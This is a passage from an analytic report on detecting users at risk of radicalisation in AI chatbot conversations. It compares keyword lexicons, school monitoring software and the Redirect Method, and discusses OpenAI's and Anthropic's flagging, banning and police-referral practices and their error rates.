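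The chatbots' replies were also a poor guide to how radicalised the simulated user was. Average risk on mainstream systems was 1.8 with curious or aggrieved users, 1.6 with committed ones and 1.7 with those who wanted to act. Claude did recognise signs of radicalisation across several messages, which suggests that a language model can make connections that a word list would miss. However, the researchers did not include conversations with history students, journalists or novelists for comparison, so nobody can calculate how often Claude would have seen radicalisation where there was none. The versions tested, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT-5.1, are no longer the newest.

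Elevate, a benchmark from the Christchurch Call Foundation and Digital Public Square, covers 11 chatbots. According to Rice's interview with Jankowicz, one set of scenarios uses simulated users who seek information, and tests whether the chatbot recognises when it should refuse or give only part of an answer. Another uses simulated users who express grievances, and tests whether the chatbot avoids making their views more extreme.

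A majority vote among judges gives each conversation a clear result but hides how close the vote was. With five judges, a conversation that three fail counts the same as one that all five fail. Where judges disagree, a detector's measured accuracy would depend partly on whose labels the testers used, as it did for the French classifier that Riabi and colleagues tested.

Replacing human judges with language models does not settle such disagreements. In *CoMPASS* (2026), two language models graded 800 simulated conversations for how much chatbots encouraged users to treat them as friends or partners. Their grades had rank correlations as high as 0.80, which would normally count as good agreement, but led to opposite conclusions in 10 of 24 planned comparisons. The models used the low end of the grading scale differently, which a rank correlation does not detect. Windeler and Rice plan to compare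 human and AI judges for Elevate, with the experts' evaluations as the standard.

Neither ISD's study nor Elevate tests whether a company can detect real at-risk users or whether a chatbot changes anyone's beliefs. *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop*, a commentary on ISD's study, notes that Claude's calming replies do not show that it can deradicalise people.

### Which weaknesses stay the same

Keyword lists also depend on language in a chat, and the problem may be worse there because people use assistants to translate. An English speaker might paste in a Turkish article about a dead soldier, with the word *şehit* in the headline, and ask for a summary. A program that uses only the English list will miss the word, and one that applies every list to every user will produce more false matches.

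The arithmetic of rare cases also carries over, since it depends only on error rates and the base rate. People use assistants for recipes, spreadsheets and homework, so even a fairly common kind of harmful message is a small share of the total. *ShareChat* reports that about 3% of user messages are toxic, and probably only a fraction of those relate to extremism. If radicalisation by chatbot is as rare as Allen believes, a lexicon meant to flag only users radicalised by a chatbot would have even lower precision than one meant to flag at-risk users in general.

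Vocabulary differs between movements and changes over time, whether people are posting online or talking to an assistant. Czerwinsky and Macdonald (2026), in *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors*, argue that many existing moderation thresholds focus on obvious names, slogans and prompts, so they miss subtler extremist material made with AI. They also object to generic categories of "violent extremist content", because jihadists, incels and the extreme right use different language and symbols. Keeping a list current could be harder for chats than for forums, because any researcher can notice a new slogan on a public forum, but normally only the company and the user can see a private conversation.

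### Narrow uses for a lexicon in chat

Lexicons remain useful for tasks in which a match has a fairly clear meaning or a mistake does little harm, such as finding references to known propaganda. The full title of a manifesto has few other meanings, so a match is good evidence that the conversation concerns that document, but weak evidence about the user, who may be a historian or a reporter. Short titles are more likely to produce false matches. *Dabiq*, for example, is the name of a Syrian town as well as a magazine. The assistant could respond to a match by checking whether the user wants an analysis of the document or a copy of it, without the company flagging the account. Czerwinsky and Macdonald recommend that AI companies and social media platforms share signals of extremist activity, and an up-to-date list of titles would be a natural thing to share.

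Spotting an assistant's refusals is another narrow task. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026) describes an entry in a contest to classify language models' written reasoning as safe or unsafe. A trained classifier had an F1 score of 83% on validation data but only 45% on the test data, which came from a different distribution. The team got 64% by using a language model to judge whether the original request was harmful and a list of more than 100 phrase patterns in 22 languages to pick out refusals. Refusals suit a word list because models tend to use stock phrases for them, such as an apology followed by "I can't help with that", whereas at-risk users have no such stock phrases.

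A lexicon can also help sort conversations for review. Lin and colleagues used Perspective this way to set aside 4,668 of their first 7,599 messages as almost certainly harmless, so that people could concentrate on the rest. Sorting saves reviewers time only if they would have read the conversations anyway. If a company uses the lexicon to choose which private chats its staff will open, the history student's essay will be ranked among the first to read and the job-seeker's six messages among the last.

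Finally, a company can use a lexicon to follow trends without identifying anyone. Nikolaev and Mattheis did something similar for training data when they estimated how common extremist documents were in a large collection. If a company knows its lexicon's error rates, it can estimate the true share of extremist conversations from the share with a flag:

true share = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

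Suppose that a lexicon with 60% recall and a false-positive rate of 1% flags 1.06% of conversations. The estimated true share is 0.06 ÷ 59, or about 0.10%. But if the false-positive rate is 1.05%, the true share is only about 0.017%, about a sixth as large.

Changes in extremism among users are easier to measure than its level, provided the lexicon's error rates stay the same, but they often won't. After a terrorist attack, thousands of people may ask an assistant about the attacker's manifesto, and the share of flagged conversations will rise even if nobody has become more extreme. To distinguish this from a real rise in extremism, the company would have to label a fresh random sample of conversations regularly.

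### Asking the user

An assistant can ask a user what an ambiguous message means, whereas a researcher who finds an ambiguous post usually has to guess. When the student pastes in a paragraph full of words from the lexicon, the assistant can ask whether it is for a course. When the job-seeker writes that somebody has to make people listen, it can ask what he has in mind. He might mean a complaint to a tribunal, or something much more worrying.

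Asking flagged users a question might make the detector more precise. In the earlier example of a million users, it flagged 98 at-risk users and 9,999 innocent ones. Suppose the assistant asks each of them what they are working on or what they mean, and 90% of the innocent users and 40% of the at-risk users give an answer that appears to clear them. About 59 at-risk and 1,000 innocent users would remain flagged. Precision would rise from 1% to about 6%, but the detector would miss 39 at-risk users it had originally flagged. The 90% and 40% are invented, and no study described here has measured the real percentages.

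Besides helping with detection, a question from the assistant gives a lonely or angry user a chance to explain without a member of staff having to read the conversation. But it has to sound like ordinary interest. If the assistant sounds suspicious every time a student mentions fascism, the student may stop using it for history, and a user who already thinks everyone is against him may take the question as confirmation. Users who want to hide their intentions can also learn which answers allay suspicion, so a claim to be writing a novel should count for less if the user then asks for a real address.

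## What has monitoring of private writing and searches shown?

Schools and anti-extremism groups have used automated monitoring, often with keyword lists, on searches, homework, emails and diaries. Such material is closer to a conversation with an AI assistant than public posts are. The published figures suggest that most alerts in schools are false. The consequences for a pupil depend on who receives the false alert, and have ranged from a talk with a counsellor to a night in jail.

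### Radicalisation word lists in British schools

The Counter-Terrorism and Security Act 2015 gave British schools a legal duty to help keep pupils out of terrorism, and software firms began selling them tools to help meet it. One of these firms, Impero, piloted a radicalisation word list in 16 places in the UK and five in the United States, according to NDTV's *Schools monitoring pupils' web use with anti-radicalisation software*. Schools Week's *New software for teachers to spy on pupils at risk of radicalisation* reports that Impero added the list to Education Pro, a program that 40% of secondary schools already used.

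Al Jazeera's *UK: Keyword warning software in schools raises red flag* (2015) describes the list, which had more than 1,000 terms with definitions. Some were general words such as "caliphate", "apostate" and "Islamism". Others came from the far right or from Islamic State propaganda, such as "YODO" ("you only die once"). The list also named groups and people that its makers considered extremist.

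When a listed term appeared on a pupil's screen, the program alerted a teacher. In Impero's demonstration, a search for "caliphate" produced a warning that the word "in conjunction with other terms may indicate support for terrorism", although the search contained no other listed term. The teacher could save a screenshot or video, which Impero suggested might be "key evidence" for the Channel panels, which decide whom the Prevent programme supports.

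Impero and the counter-extremism organisation Quilliam, which advised on the list, said that one search proved nothing and that teachers should look for patterns. That is sensible, but a pupil who spends half a term studying the Ottoman caliphate will also produce a pattern of flagged searches.

A presentation about Impero's classroom-monitoring software named Raza Nadim as an extremist. Nadim was the spokesman for a group that encourages Muslims to take part in politics. According to BuzzFeed News' *Company That Designs Classroom-Monitoring Software Is Accused Of Targeting Muslim Activists*, Impero apologised to him and removed all real names from the pilot. Quilliam said it had suggested some phrases for the keyword list, including far-right ones, but had not decided what went on it.

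Nadim also predicted that teachers would begin to treat a Muslim child differently after a search for "caliphate". A list with several words from Islamic history and theology probably matches more of what Muslim pupils read and write, but this concern is based on the list's contents and testimony, not on a count of alerts by religion.

The wider history of Prevent gave Muslim families reasons to be suspicious. *Preventing Education?*, a human rights report, says the first published strategy, in 2006, explicitly targeted Muslims and allocated money to areas in proportion to their Muslim population. The report adds that a government review in 2010–11 found this targeting wrong and acknowledged Muslims' concern that the state was spying on them. Open Society Justice Initiative's *Eroding Trust* concludes that Prevent damages trust between teachers and students, but it covers the whole programme,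 so it cannot show how much of the damage came from software.

Teachers can make similar mistakes without a word list. The Independent's *School calls police because pupil visited UKIP website on class computer* describes a 15-year-old who said he had looked up UKIP, a legal political party, after a class discussion about immigration. Staff reported him to the police, who interviewed him.

A list of ideological terms may also miss many of the children adults worry about most. The Children's Commissioner found that 71% of children referred to Prevent in the year to March 2025 had no specific extremist ideology. These children might talk constantly about weapons, idolise well-known attackers or share videos of beheadings. A word list could include attackers' names, but terms such as "caliphate" and "apostate" would not help identify these children.

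### Most British alerts are false

The most detailed British figures come from Senso's *End of Term Report* (2025). Senso monitors school computers, and its staff check each match, or "capture". The firm recorded 173,260 captures in the 2024/25 school year. By the summer, about 73% of them were false positives, even after Senso had reduced false positives by 15%.

Senso's lists cover bullying, self-harm and many other problems as well as extremism. Those other problems are far more common among pupils than radicalisation, so a radicalisation list used alone would probably produce a higher share of false alerts.

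Schoolwork caused many of the errors. Lessons on ancient Egypt triggered "ISIS", presumably because of the goddess Isis, and Senso wrote extra matching rules to reduce them. False positives fell sharply in the evenings, at weekends and in the holidays. Each weekend produced only about 200 captures, but 6.5% of these needed immediate attention, compared with about 1.5% of all captures in the summer term. A chatbot company should likewise expect more false positives during term time.

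Senso sorts its lists by severity, which makes it possible to check whether weighting the words helps. Its percentages for the summer term imply roughly these counts:

| Severity of the matched list | Captures | Needing immediate attention | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent or critical | 17,300 | 540 | 3.1% |
| Low, medium or high | 49,200 | 520 | 1.0% |

A match on a severe list was about three times as likely to need immediate attention. But a school that read only those matches would have missed about half of the most serious cases, because pupils in trouble often used lower-ranked words.

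In *3 Ways DSLs Can Reduce False Positives on Digital Monitoring Systems*, Smoothwall, another British monitoring firm, gives examples of harmless text that a plain keyword system would flag, including "Best way to kill time between classes?" Smoothwall sells human review as the solution. In *Best in Class Filtering*, it advertises that its moderators eliminate 99% of false alarms. The service also covers what pupils type to AI chatbots. The 99% figure is a sales claim, and it doesn't measure how many real cases the moderators dismiss.

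*Appropriate Monitoring for Schools* (2026), the UK Safer Internet Centre's guidance, distinguishes "active" monitoring, in which school staff handle alerts, from "pro-active" monitoring, in which an outside firm manages them or helps to do so. Under the guidance, schools should understand how to report false positives and false negatives to the supplier. They should also consider whether the system can handle the languages their pupils use, though the guidance sets no required accuracy for any language. Monitoring should cover 21 kinds of content, including terrorism, and the system should log what pupils create with generative AI.

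### Alerts in American schools

American schools mostly monitor for self-harm, bullying and violence rather than radicalisation. In the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Hidden Harms* (2022), 89% of teachers said their school used monitoring technology. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer and Bloss, 2025) identified 14 companies that offer such monitoring and analysed their websites. Twelve said they monitored pupils around the clock, including outside school. Ten used AI to flag activity, but only six reported having a team of people to check the flags.

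Gaggle, one of the largest school monitoring firms, monitors about six million pupils in some 1,500 school districts, according to AP News' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence* (2025). A machine-learning program scans what pupils write or search for on school devices and accounts. It sends a screenshot of anything worrying to Gaggle's staff, who alert the school if they think the problem might be serious. If they see imminent danger, they phone the school, and in rare cases where nobody answers, they may ask the police to check on the pupil.

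The figures below for Vancouver and Owasso come from AP News, and those for Lawrence and Polk County come from Lurye (2025), *Schools are using AI to spy on students*.

| District | Period | Alerts | What is known about them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence, Kansas | 10 months | Over 1,200 | Officials judged almost two-thirds to be non-issues |
| Vancouver, Washington | One year | Not given | They concerned nearly 2,200 pupils, about 10% of the district |
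| Owasso, Oklahoma | One school year | Nearly 1,000 | 281 concerned suicide and 168 harassment |
| Polk County, Florida | Four years | Nearly 500 | They led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations |

Homework caused more than 200 of the false alarms in Lawrence, about a quarter of them. Gaggle's staff usually check alerts before a school sees them. If they did so in Lawrence, most of the alerts were still wrong after human review. Gaggle uses machine learning, but its errors resemble those of a keyword lexicon. A former pupil said the software flagged her for editing a friend's college essay because the essay contained the words "mental health".

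A counsellor in Vancouver's school district received only three or four alerts a month, but within a year one pupil in ten had been flagged at least once. At the district's arts school the figure was about one in four, perhaps because its pupils write more fiction and poetry. One false alarm was about a short story with a mildly violent scene.

Gaggle's supporters can point out that a third of the alerts in Lawrence did reveal a problem. School officials there say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Some staff in Vancouver see value even in false alarms, because they give counsellors a reason to meet pupils for the first time.

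It is harder to tell what would have happened without the software. AP News found no independent research showing that it measurably reduces suicide or violence, and cites a 2023 RAND study that found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks. Vancouver paid Gaggle $328,036 for three school years, about the cost of one extra counsellor. It may therefore be more useful to compare the software with an extra counsellor than with doing nothing.

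### What happened to the pupils

The same kind of alert has led to very different outcomes. In August 2023, classmates in Tennessee teased a 13-year-old girl by calling her Mexican, and one asked what she was planning for Thursday. She replied with a joke about killing Mexicans. Gaggle's software flagged the joke, and police arrested her that morning. According to her family, officers interrogated and strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest.

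Tennessee had passed a law that year requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. Gaggle's chief executive said the school had misused the product, which he intended for early intervention, and that he wished staff had treated the joke as "a teachable moment". But a company can't control what recipients do with its flags, especially where the law requires a particular response.

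In Polk County, about one alert in seven led the authorities to hospitalise a pupil for a mental health examination under a Florida law that does not require the pupil's consent. Some of these pupils may have been in serious danger. Lurye also quotes a lawyer who says many children remember the examination as traumatic, so even a correct alert can do harm if the response is bad.

Surveys suggest that punishment and contact with the police are common. In *Hidden Harms*, 78% of teachers at monitored schools said the software had flagged pupils for disciplinary action. In an email about the same research, the Center for Democracy and Technology said 44% knew of contact with the police. These figures count teachers who know of at least one case, so they do not show what proportion of alerts lead to either outcome.

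Alerts can also expose pupils' secrets to teachers or parents. At least six Vancouver pupils may have been outed to school staff after writing about their sexuality or gender. In Durham, North Carolina, a teacher promised a pupil that an assignment about mental health would be confidential, without knowing that the school was testing Gaggle. The software then alerted officials to what the pupil had written. A self-harm alert in Durham also reportedly led to a pupil being outed to an unsupportive family. Durham's school board stopped using Gaggle in 2023.

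Stored alerts can also leak. Vancouver accidentally gave reporters almost 3,500 unredacted documents, including poems, diary entries and role-play with AI chatbots. Anyone with a link to a document could open it without a password. Gaggle now restricts access after 72 hours, but keeps the links open until then so that emergency contacts can respond quickly.

An alert also achieves little if nobody acts on it. Owasso's schools received 168 alerts about harassment in the year a pupil died by suicide after relentless bullying. A federal investigation found that the district had responded to some families' reports of sexual harassment with "deliberate indifference".

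### The Redirect Method

The Redirect Method also starts with a keyword match, but it does not identify or report the person searching. Jigsaw, a Google unit, piloted it in 2016 with Moonshot, a company that works against online extremism. Moonshot's *The Redirect Method* explains that the organisers choose terms associated with a particular harm and buy advertisements that appear when somebody searches for them. The advertisements lead to existing videos that challenge extremist claims, including some not made for that purpose.

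The pilot ran in English and Arabic and targeted people interested in Islamic State. Moonshot and the Anti-Defamation League (ADL) later ran an American version that also covered white supremacism. According to The New York Times' *White Extremism Faces a Subversive Foe Online*, the most common searches for white supremacist material included "RaHoWa" (short for "Racial Holy War"), "Ku Klux Klan phone number" and "swastika tattoo".

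These entries are phrased the way people search, unlike words extracted from propaganda magazines. A search for the Klan's phone number is a fairly good sign that somebody wants to contact the Klan, though that person could be a reporter. "Swastika tattoo" is more ambiguous, because the person may want one removed.

RSIS (2016) reports that the pilot drew more than 320,000 people to the videos over eight weeks. They watched up to 500,000 minutes in total, or roughly a minute and a half each. People clicked on the advertisements about three times as often as on typical ones. For the American version, ADL's *4,000+ Google clicks so far that countered extremism rather than feeding it* reports that the advertisements appeared more than 200,000 times and received over 4,000 clicks, a rate of about 2%.

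These numbers do not show whether the videos changed anyone's mind. Some viewers may have been researchers, and some Islamic State supporters may have watched in order to disagree. Helmus and Klein's 2018 case study for RAND examined how the campaign operated. The abstract published by VOX-Pol concludes that the advertisements could effectively expose people searching for violent jihadist material to opposing videos, but the study did not establish how the videos affected viewers' beliefs. Chicago Policy Review's *Can Online Ads Help Prevent Violent Extremism?* (2019) summarises RAND's argument that campaigners should also measure changes in beliefs or behaviour.

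A randomised test would come closer to an answer. The organisers could show the advertisements for a random half of the matching searches and compare what the two groups searched for afterwards. RAND's *Evaluating Programs That Counter Violent Extremism* notes that researchers have not used randomised trials extensively in this field. One obstacle is that the test would have to link each person's searches over time, which would weaken the method's main privacy advantage. Even if a search company published only totals for each group, it would still have to link the searches.

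The table compares what could follow a match in four systems, whether or not the match was correct.

| System | Who learns of the match | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Redirect Method | Nobody needs to | An advertisement |
| Impero's word list | A teacher | A conversation, a saved screenshot or a referral to Channel |
| Gaggle | The firm's reviewers, then school staff | Support, a call to parents, discipline or police involvement |
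| Snapchat's detection software | The company, then the FBI | An arrest |

The last row comes from a case Lurye describes, in which a teenage girl joked about school shootings in a private Snapchat story and police arrested her within hours. If her joke had triggered only an advertisement, the mistake would have wasted a few seconds of her time. But an advertisement would also have done little to stop a real plan to attack a school. Systems that notify somebody can stop an attack, which is the main argument for accepting their greater risk to innocent people.

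A chatbot that responds to a keyword match only with a more careful reply uses the match much as the Redirect Method does. It can also explain why a claim is misleading, while an advertisement can only offer a link. But the Redirect Method's record provides little evidence about whether the chatbot's approach would work.

### Does monitoring stop people from asking?

Monitoring can affect people who never trigger an alert. Researchers call it a chilling effect when people avoid lawful reading, writing or requests for help because someone may be watching. A girl in an Oklahoma family interviewed by AP News said she was "too scared to be curious" after she learned of the monitoring software Gaggle, and she stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, including questions about her period.

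The main statistical study, Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016), examined traffic to Wikipedia articles before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Penney tracked 48 articles on subjects such as "car bomb" and "Taliban", according to The Washington Times (2016). Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* reports that he took the subjects from a list of terrorism-related keywords used by the US Department of Homeland Security and studied 32 months of traffic.

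Traffic to the articles fell immediately after the revelations. Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016), a summary from the institute where Penney was a fellow, puts the fall at nearly 30%, while The Intercept (2016) gives 20%. By either figure, many people seem to have stopped reading encyclopedia articles that were legal to read.

An article republished by Strategic Study India (2016) suggests another explanation, that people may have lost interest in terrorism because news about surveillance dominated the media for months. This would not obviously explain why traffic fell further for the topics that survey respondents considered most sensitive, which favours Penney's explanation. But the data are counts of page views, so they cannot show who stopped reading, or whether any of those people were at risk of radicalisation.

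About half of the pupils surveyed by the Center for Democracy and Technology also said they were uncomfortable expressing their true thoughts and feelings online when they knew somebody was monitoring them. The survey does not measure how much they actually hold back. Others change how they write. The Vancouver counsellor considered Gaggle good at catching suicide and self-harm, but said pupils found a workaround once they knew it was flagging them.

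There is much less evidence about chatbots. Senso noticed pupils typing hurtful and aggressive language into an educational AI tool, and inferred that children are far less inhibited there. But Senso's staff see only messages that trigger a match, so pupils who decided to keep quiet would not appear in its data. Neither Penney's study nor the survey of pupils measured whether people tell a chatbot less when they know staff might read the conversation.

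Expectations of privacy probably matter. Gaggle's chief executive argues that a school's computer is the wrong place for unlimited self-exploration, and a pupil can understand that the school owns the laptop. An adult who writes to an assistant at home, on a personal phone, has less reason to expect anyone else to read the messages. Lurye quotes a lawyer who says that even pupils often believe they are chatting privately. At one Florida school, monitoring software picked up a threat to a teacher that two pupils had typed and then deleted. A company that does not tell users about its monitoring may avoid a chilling effect at first, but users could feel betrayed when they find out, as happened in Durham.

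For a company trying to prevent radicalisation, a chilling effect could cancel out the benefit of monitoring. Suppose 50 at-risk users would ask an assistant about an extremist movement, and a good answer would help one in five of them, or ten people. If 20% don't ask because they have heard about the monitoring, only 40 ask and good answers help eight. The monitoring must then help at least two more people to make up the loss, without counting the innocent users who also stopped asking. The 20% figure comes from Wikipedia readers, and the real figure for chatbot users could be much higher or lower.

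Knowing that somebody is reading can also encourage people to write. In a school district near Seattle, a pupil who may have been a victim of trafficking deliberately used Gaggle to reach a member of staff. The district's former superintendent called it the pupil's "way of asking for help". The pupil knew who would read the message and apparently trusted them, but chatbot users usually have no way to know or trust whoever might read theirs.

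## What do AI companies do after a flag, and what does the law allow or require?

AI companies scan conversations for signs of violence and report a small number of users to the police. OpenAI gives the fullest account of how it does this, but it describes no procedure for a user who is drifting towards an extremist movement and has threatened nobody. The law generally allows companies to report dangerous users but doesn't require them to. European data-protection law restricts the records they can keep about users' beliefs.

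### OpenAI's process, step by step

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a process that starts before any flag. The company trains ChatGPT to refuse requests that could help someone plan violence and to omit operational details when answering factual questions. It also trains the model to notice warning signs that become clear only over one long conversation or several conversations.

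Separate automated systems scan what users write and do. OpenAI's tools include classifiers, reasoning models, hash-matching and blocklists. A reasoning model is a language model that works through a question in writing before answering, so it can consider context. Hash-matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known prohibited files. A blocklist is a list of forbidden items, which may be words, web addresses or accounts. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* also lists these tools, but it doesn't give the contents of the blocklists or the number of flags they cause. It is therefore unclear how much of the system, if any, relies on a keyword lexicon.

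Trained staff then review each flagged account or conversation. They look at the surrounding messages and the user's behaviour over time, because automated systems can miss what a user intended. They can dismiss the flag, find that the user has broken the rules, or pass the case on for closer examination.

If the user has committed a bannable offence, OpenAI aims to close all of their accounts immediately. The user can appeal. For lesser breaches, the company may send a warning or restrict the account.

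Staff investigate a limited number of cases more deeply, using structured criteria to assess the risk. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", and does not require the user to have named a target, a weapon and a date. If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, OpenAI may also alert the parent to signs of acute distress, without showing them the conversation.

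All of these steps are designed for users who may hurt somebody. OpenAI mentions terrorism, threats and attacks on communities, but not radicalisation. A reviewer reading the job-seeker's six messages from the earlier example would find no threat, no plan and probably no breach of the rules. The reviewer would most likely dismiss the flag, and the man would get no help beyond the chatbot's replies.

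### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system detected a ChatGPT account that appeared to break the company's rules on violence. Staff reviewed the account, banned it and decided not to tell the police. About eight months later, the 18-year-old user killed eight people and injured about 25 in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge before taking her own life, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

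OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained in a letter to Canada's minister for AI why the company had not referred the account (O'Leary, 2026). Reviewers had considered a referral but had not found "credible and imminent planning", which was the threshold at the time. OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible and brought in mental health and behavioural experts to help with difficult cases. It would have referred the account under the new criteria.

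The ban did not keep the attacker off ChatGPT either. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who returned, but the company discovered a second account only after the attacker's name became public. O'Leary promised to improve that system, periodically review the thresholds of the automated detectors and set up direct contacts with the Canadian police.

The flag was therefore correct and came months before the attack. The dispute is about what OpenAI did next. A better word list would not have helped, because the account had already reached human reviewers. The letter also does not say which of OpenAI's tools detected the account, so the case is not evidence that keywords work.

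According to the letter, OpenAI began working with the experts "several months" before February 2026, so at least some of the changes probably predate the shooting. In that case, the new criteria could have helped only if staff had reviewed accounts they had already closed. A company that lowers its threshold has to decide whether to re-examine a growing number of old cases.

The old threshold was clearly too high for this user. Whether it was too high in general depends on how many other accounts looked equally worrying, which the Tumbler Ridge case alone cannot show, and the letter gives no figure. If there were 20 such accounts a year and one belonged to a future attacker, reporting them all would bring 19 other people to the attention of the police, which most people would probably accept. If there were 5,000, it would bring 4,999 other people to their attention.

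One case also cannot show how many attackers the system never flags, or what the police would have done with a report. They might have found weapons, or interviewed a teenager who had not yet committed a crime and closed the file, as British police did with Axel Rudakubana's three referrals.

### More than 200 referrals in three months

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI published its first figure since the shooting that indicates how many referrals it makes to police. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it made more than 200 between July and September and that they were helping to disrupt violent plots. OpenAI did not say which countries the referrals went to, how many led to arrests or how many it had made in earlier quarters.

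If ChatGPT still has at least the 800 million weekly users it had in 2025, 200 referrals a quarter is at most about one a year for every million users. The Prevent programme in England and Wales receives about one referral a year for every 6,000 residents. The difference shows that OpenAI's referrals are very different from a programme for finding at-risk users, but not that either rate is wrong, because teachers and doctors refer people to Prevent on much earlier and vaguer signs.

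The total also doesn't measure accuracy. Calculating precision would require knowing how many of the 200 people were really dangerous, and an arrest does not prove that someone was. OpenAI's post links to a news report about a farmer in Brazil, whom police accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. According to Rijo, OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

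His lawyer says he is not guilty and objects that OpenAI gave investigators the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators may have had trouble telling whether he was proposing something or answering a question. The dates show that the case is not one of the 200. If his 54 days ended on 13 August, police arrested him around 20 June, before the quarter began.

OpenAI also announced milder measures in its post. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when a user appears to be fixating on violence, and that OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such chats. If a user's recent chats contain warning signs, ChatGPT will also be more cautious with information that could be misused. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement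 Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) points out that the post does not define those signs.

Ending a chat is a much smaller step than calling the police, so OpenAI can set a lower threshold for it. But fixation was not among the strongest predictors of violence in Almond and colleagues' survey of people who had made threats, and a novelist can spend weeks writing about one murder. A user whose chat is ended may never learn why.

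One restriction applies to all users, flagged or not. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks, including which weapons the attackers used and how they got them, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. This removes the need to distinguish a history student from a future attacker, but the student gets a worse answer. Users can still ask about an attack's effects on victims and how to spot warning signs.

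OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and to update it every six months. It has promised anonymised examples and "relevant data", but Rijo notes that it has not committed to publishing referrals by country, the number of bans or the number of chats it ends. Outsiders could learn most from the share of flags that reviewers dismiss, broken down by language.

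OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 28 emergency government requests for data from January to June 2026. In the following three months, OpenAI made at least seven times as many referrals to the authorities. In cases of possible violence, OpenAI therefore seems to approach the authorities more often than they make emergency requests to it.

### Anthropic and other companies

Less is known about Anthropic's process, and most of what is known comes from two cases. In August 2026, a Claude user wrote on a Friday afternoon that he had bought a rifle and named the company's chief executive as his target. According to Brinsa, Anthropic alerted the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and banned the account. The man told a local newspaper he had been joking, and by early September the police had not arrested him. A delay of more than three days would be long for an imminent threat,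 but neither case shows how quickly Anthropic usually acts.

The second case began on 26 September, when a woman in Florida told Claude that she would "shoot up" a sheriff's office. The next day, she wrote that she had a new gun. Constantin (2026) writes in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* that an automated system passed the messages to human reviewers, who reported them. Deputies arrested her, and by 30 September she faced a felony charge. She later said she used AI like a diary.

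According to the arrest report, Anthropic's platform monitors for "key phrases" and potentially threatening content. This is the clearest suggestion that a major chatbot company uses something like a lexicon, but the wording is the investigators', and they may have been describing a trained classifier in everyday language. Even if a keyword triggered the flag, the message was an explicit threat, which is the kind a word list detects best.

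Anthropic's privacy policy lets it share personal data with the police when it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to people or property. That wording is broader than OpenAI's because it includes property and does not require the harm to be imminent. The policy permits sharing but does not specify when Anthropic will do it. Brinsa objects that Anthropic has published no threshold for a referral and does not explain who makes the decision or how quickly.

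Police reports are rare compared with bans. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* records 11.4 million banned accounts from January to June 2026. An account can be banned for any breach of the company's policies, including using Claude from a country where it isn't allowed, so the total doesn't show how many users were violent or extremist.

### From a changed reply to a police report

A company that suspects a user is at risk has several possible responses. The table lists them from mildest to most severe.

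| Response | Cost to an innocent user | What can go wrong with an at-risk user |
|---|---|---|
| A changed reply | A less useful answer | The user may not notice |
| An offer of support | Annoyance or embarrassment | The user can ignore it |
| Human review | A stranger reads private messages | The reviewer may find no breach and close the case |
| A pause or ban | Loss of the tool and perhaps of past work | The user can open another account or switch to another chatbot |
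| Referral to a prevention service | An outside body has a record of suspected extremism | The user may refuse help |
| A report to the police | Questioning or arrest | Police contact may deepen a grievance |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have hired ThroughLine, a New Zealand start-up, to connect users with helplines when a chatbot detects signs of self-harm, domestic violence or an eating disorder. Reuters' *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (2026) reports that ThroughLine has a network of 1,600 helplines in 180 countries and wants to add violent extremism to the problems it covers.

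The planned service would probably combine a specially trained chatbot with referrals to people who can help. In April 2026, ThroughLine was testing the technology but had not set a release date or decided whether the service would ever alert the authorities. A user who might accept confidential help would have good reason to refuse it if the service might pass the conversation to the police.

Knowing when to offer the service will also be harder. Someone who says they want to die has usually described the problem a helpline handles, whereas someone who says that a group of online friends finally makes sense of the world has not asked for help and may not think anything is wrong.

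Bans are simple, but they mainly protect the company's service. The Tumbler Ridge attacker had a second account. A 2025 New York University study cited by Reuters found that stricter moderation had driven sympathisers of militant groups to less regulated services such as Telegram. Elliot Taylor, who founded ThroughLine, worries that when a chatbot cuts off someone who has just disclosed a crisis, "no one knows that happened". A ban is reasonable for someone using a chatbot to plan an attack, but for an at-risk user it may end the only conversation in which they heard any disagreement.

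Referral to a prevention service would be a middle option between a helpline and the police, but it depends on what services exist where the user lives. Britain has Prevent's Channel panels, but a company with users in 180 countries would find nothing comparable in many of them. In some countries, the prevention service might be a branch of the security police.

### Where should the threshold for reporting be?

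Researchers at New York University's Center on Tech Policy have proposed separate rules for what a company does itself and what it reports to the government. Under their framework, as summarised in the Social Science Research Council's *Between 988 and 911*, a company should refer a user to the authorities only after a human reviewer has found a credible, specific and imminent threat of serious violence. It could decide for itself how to handle conversations that are worrying but not clearly illegal. It could direct users in crisis to 988, the American suicide and crisis line. The 911 in the title is the emergency number for the police.

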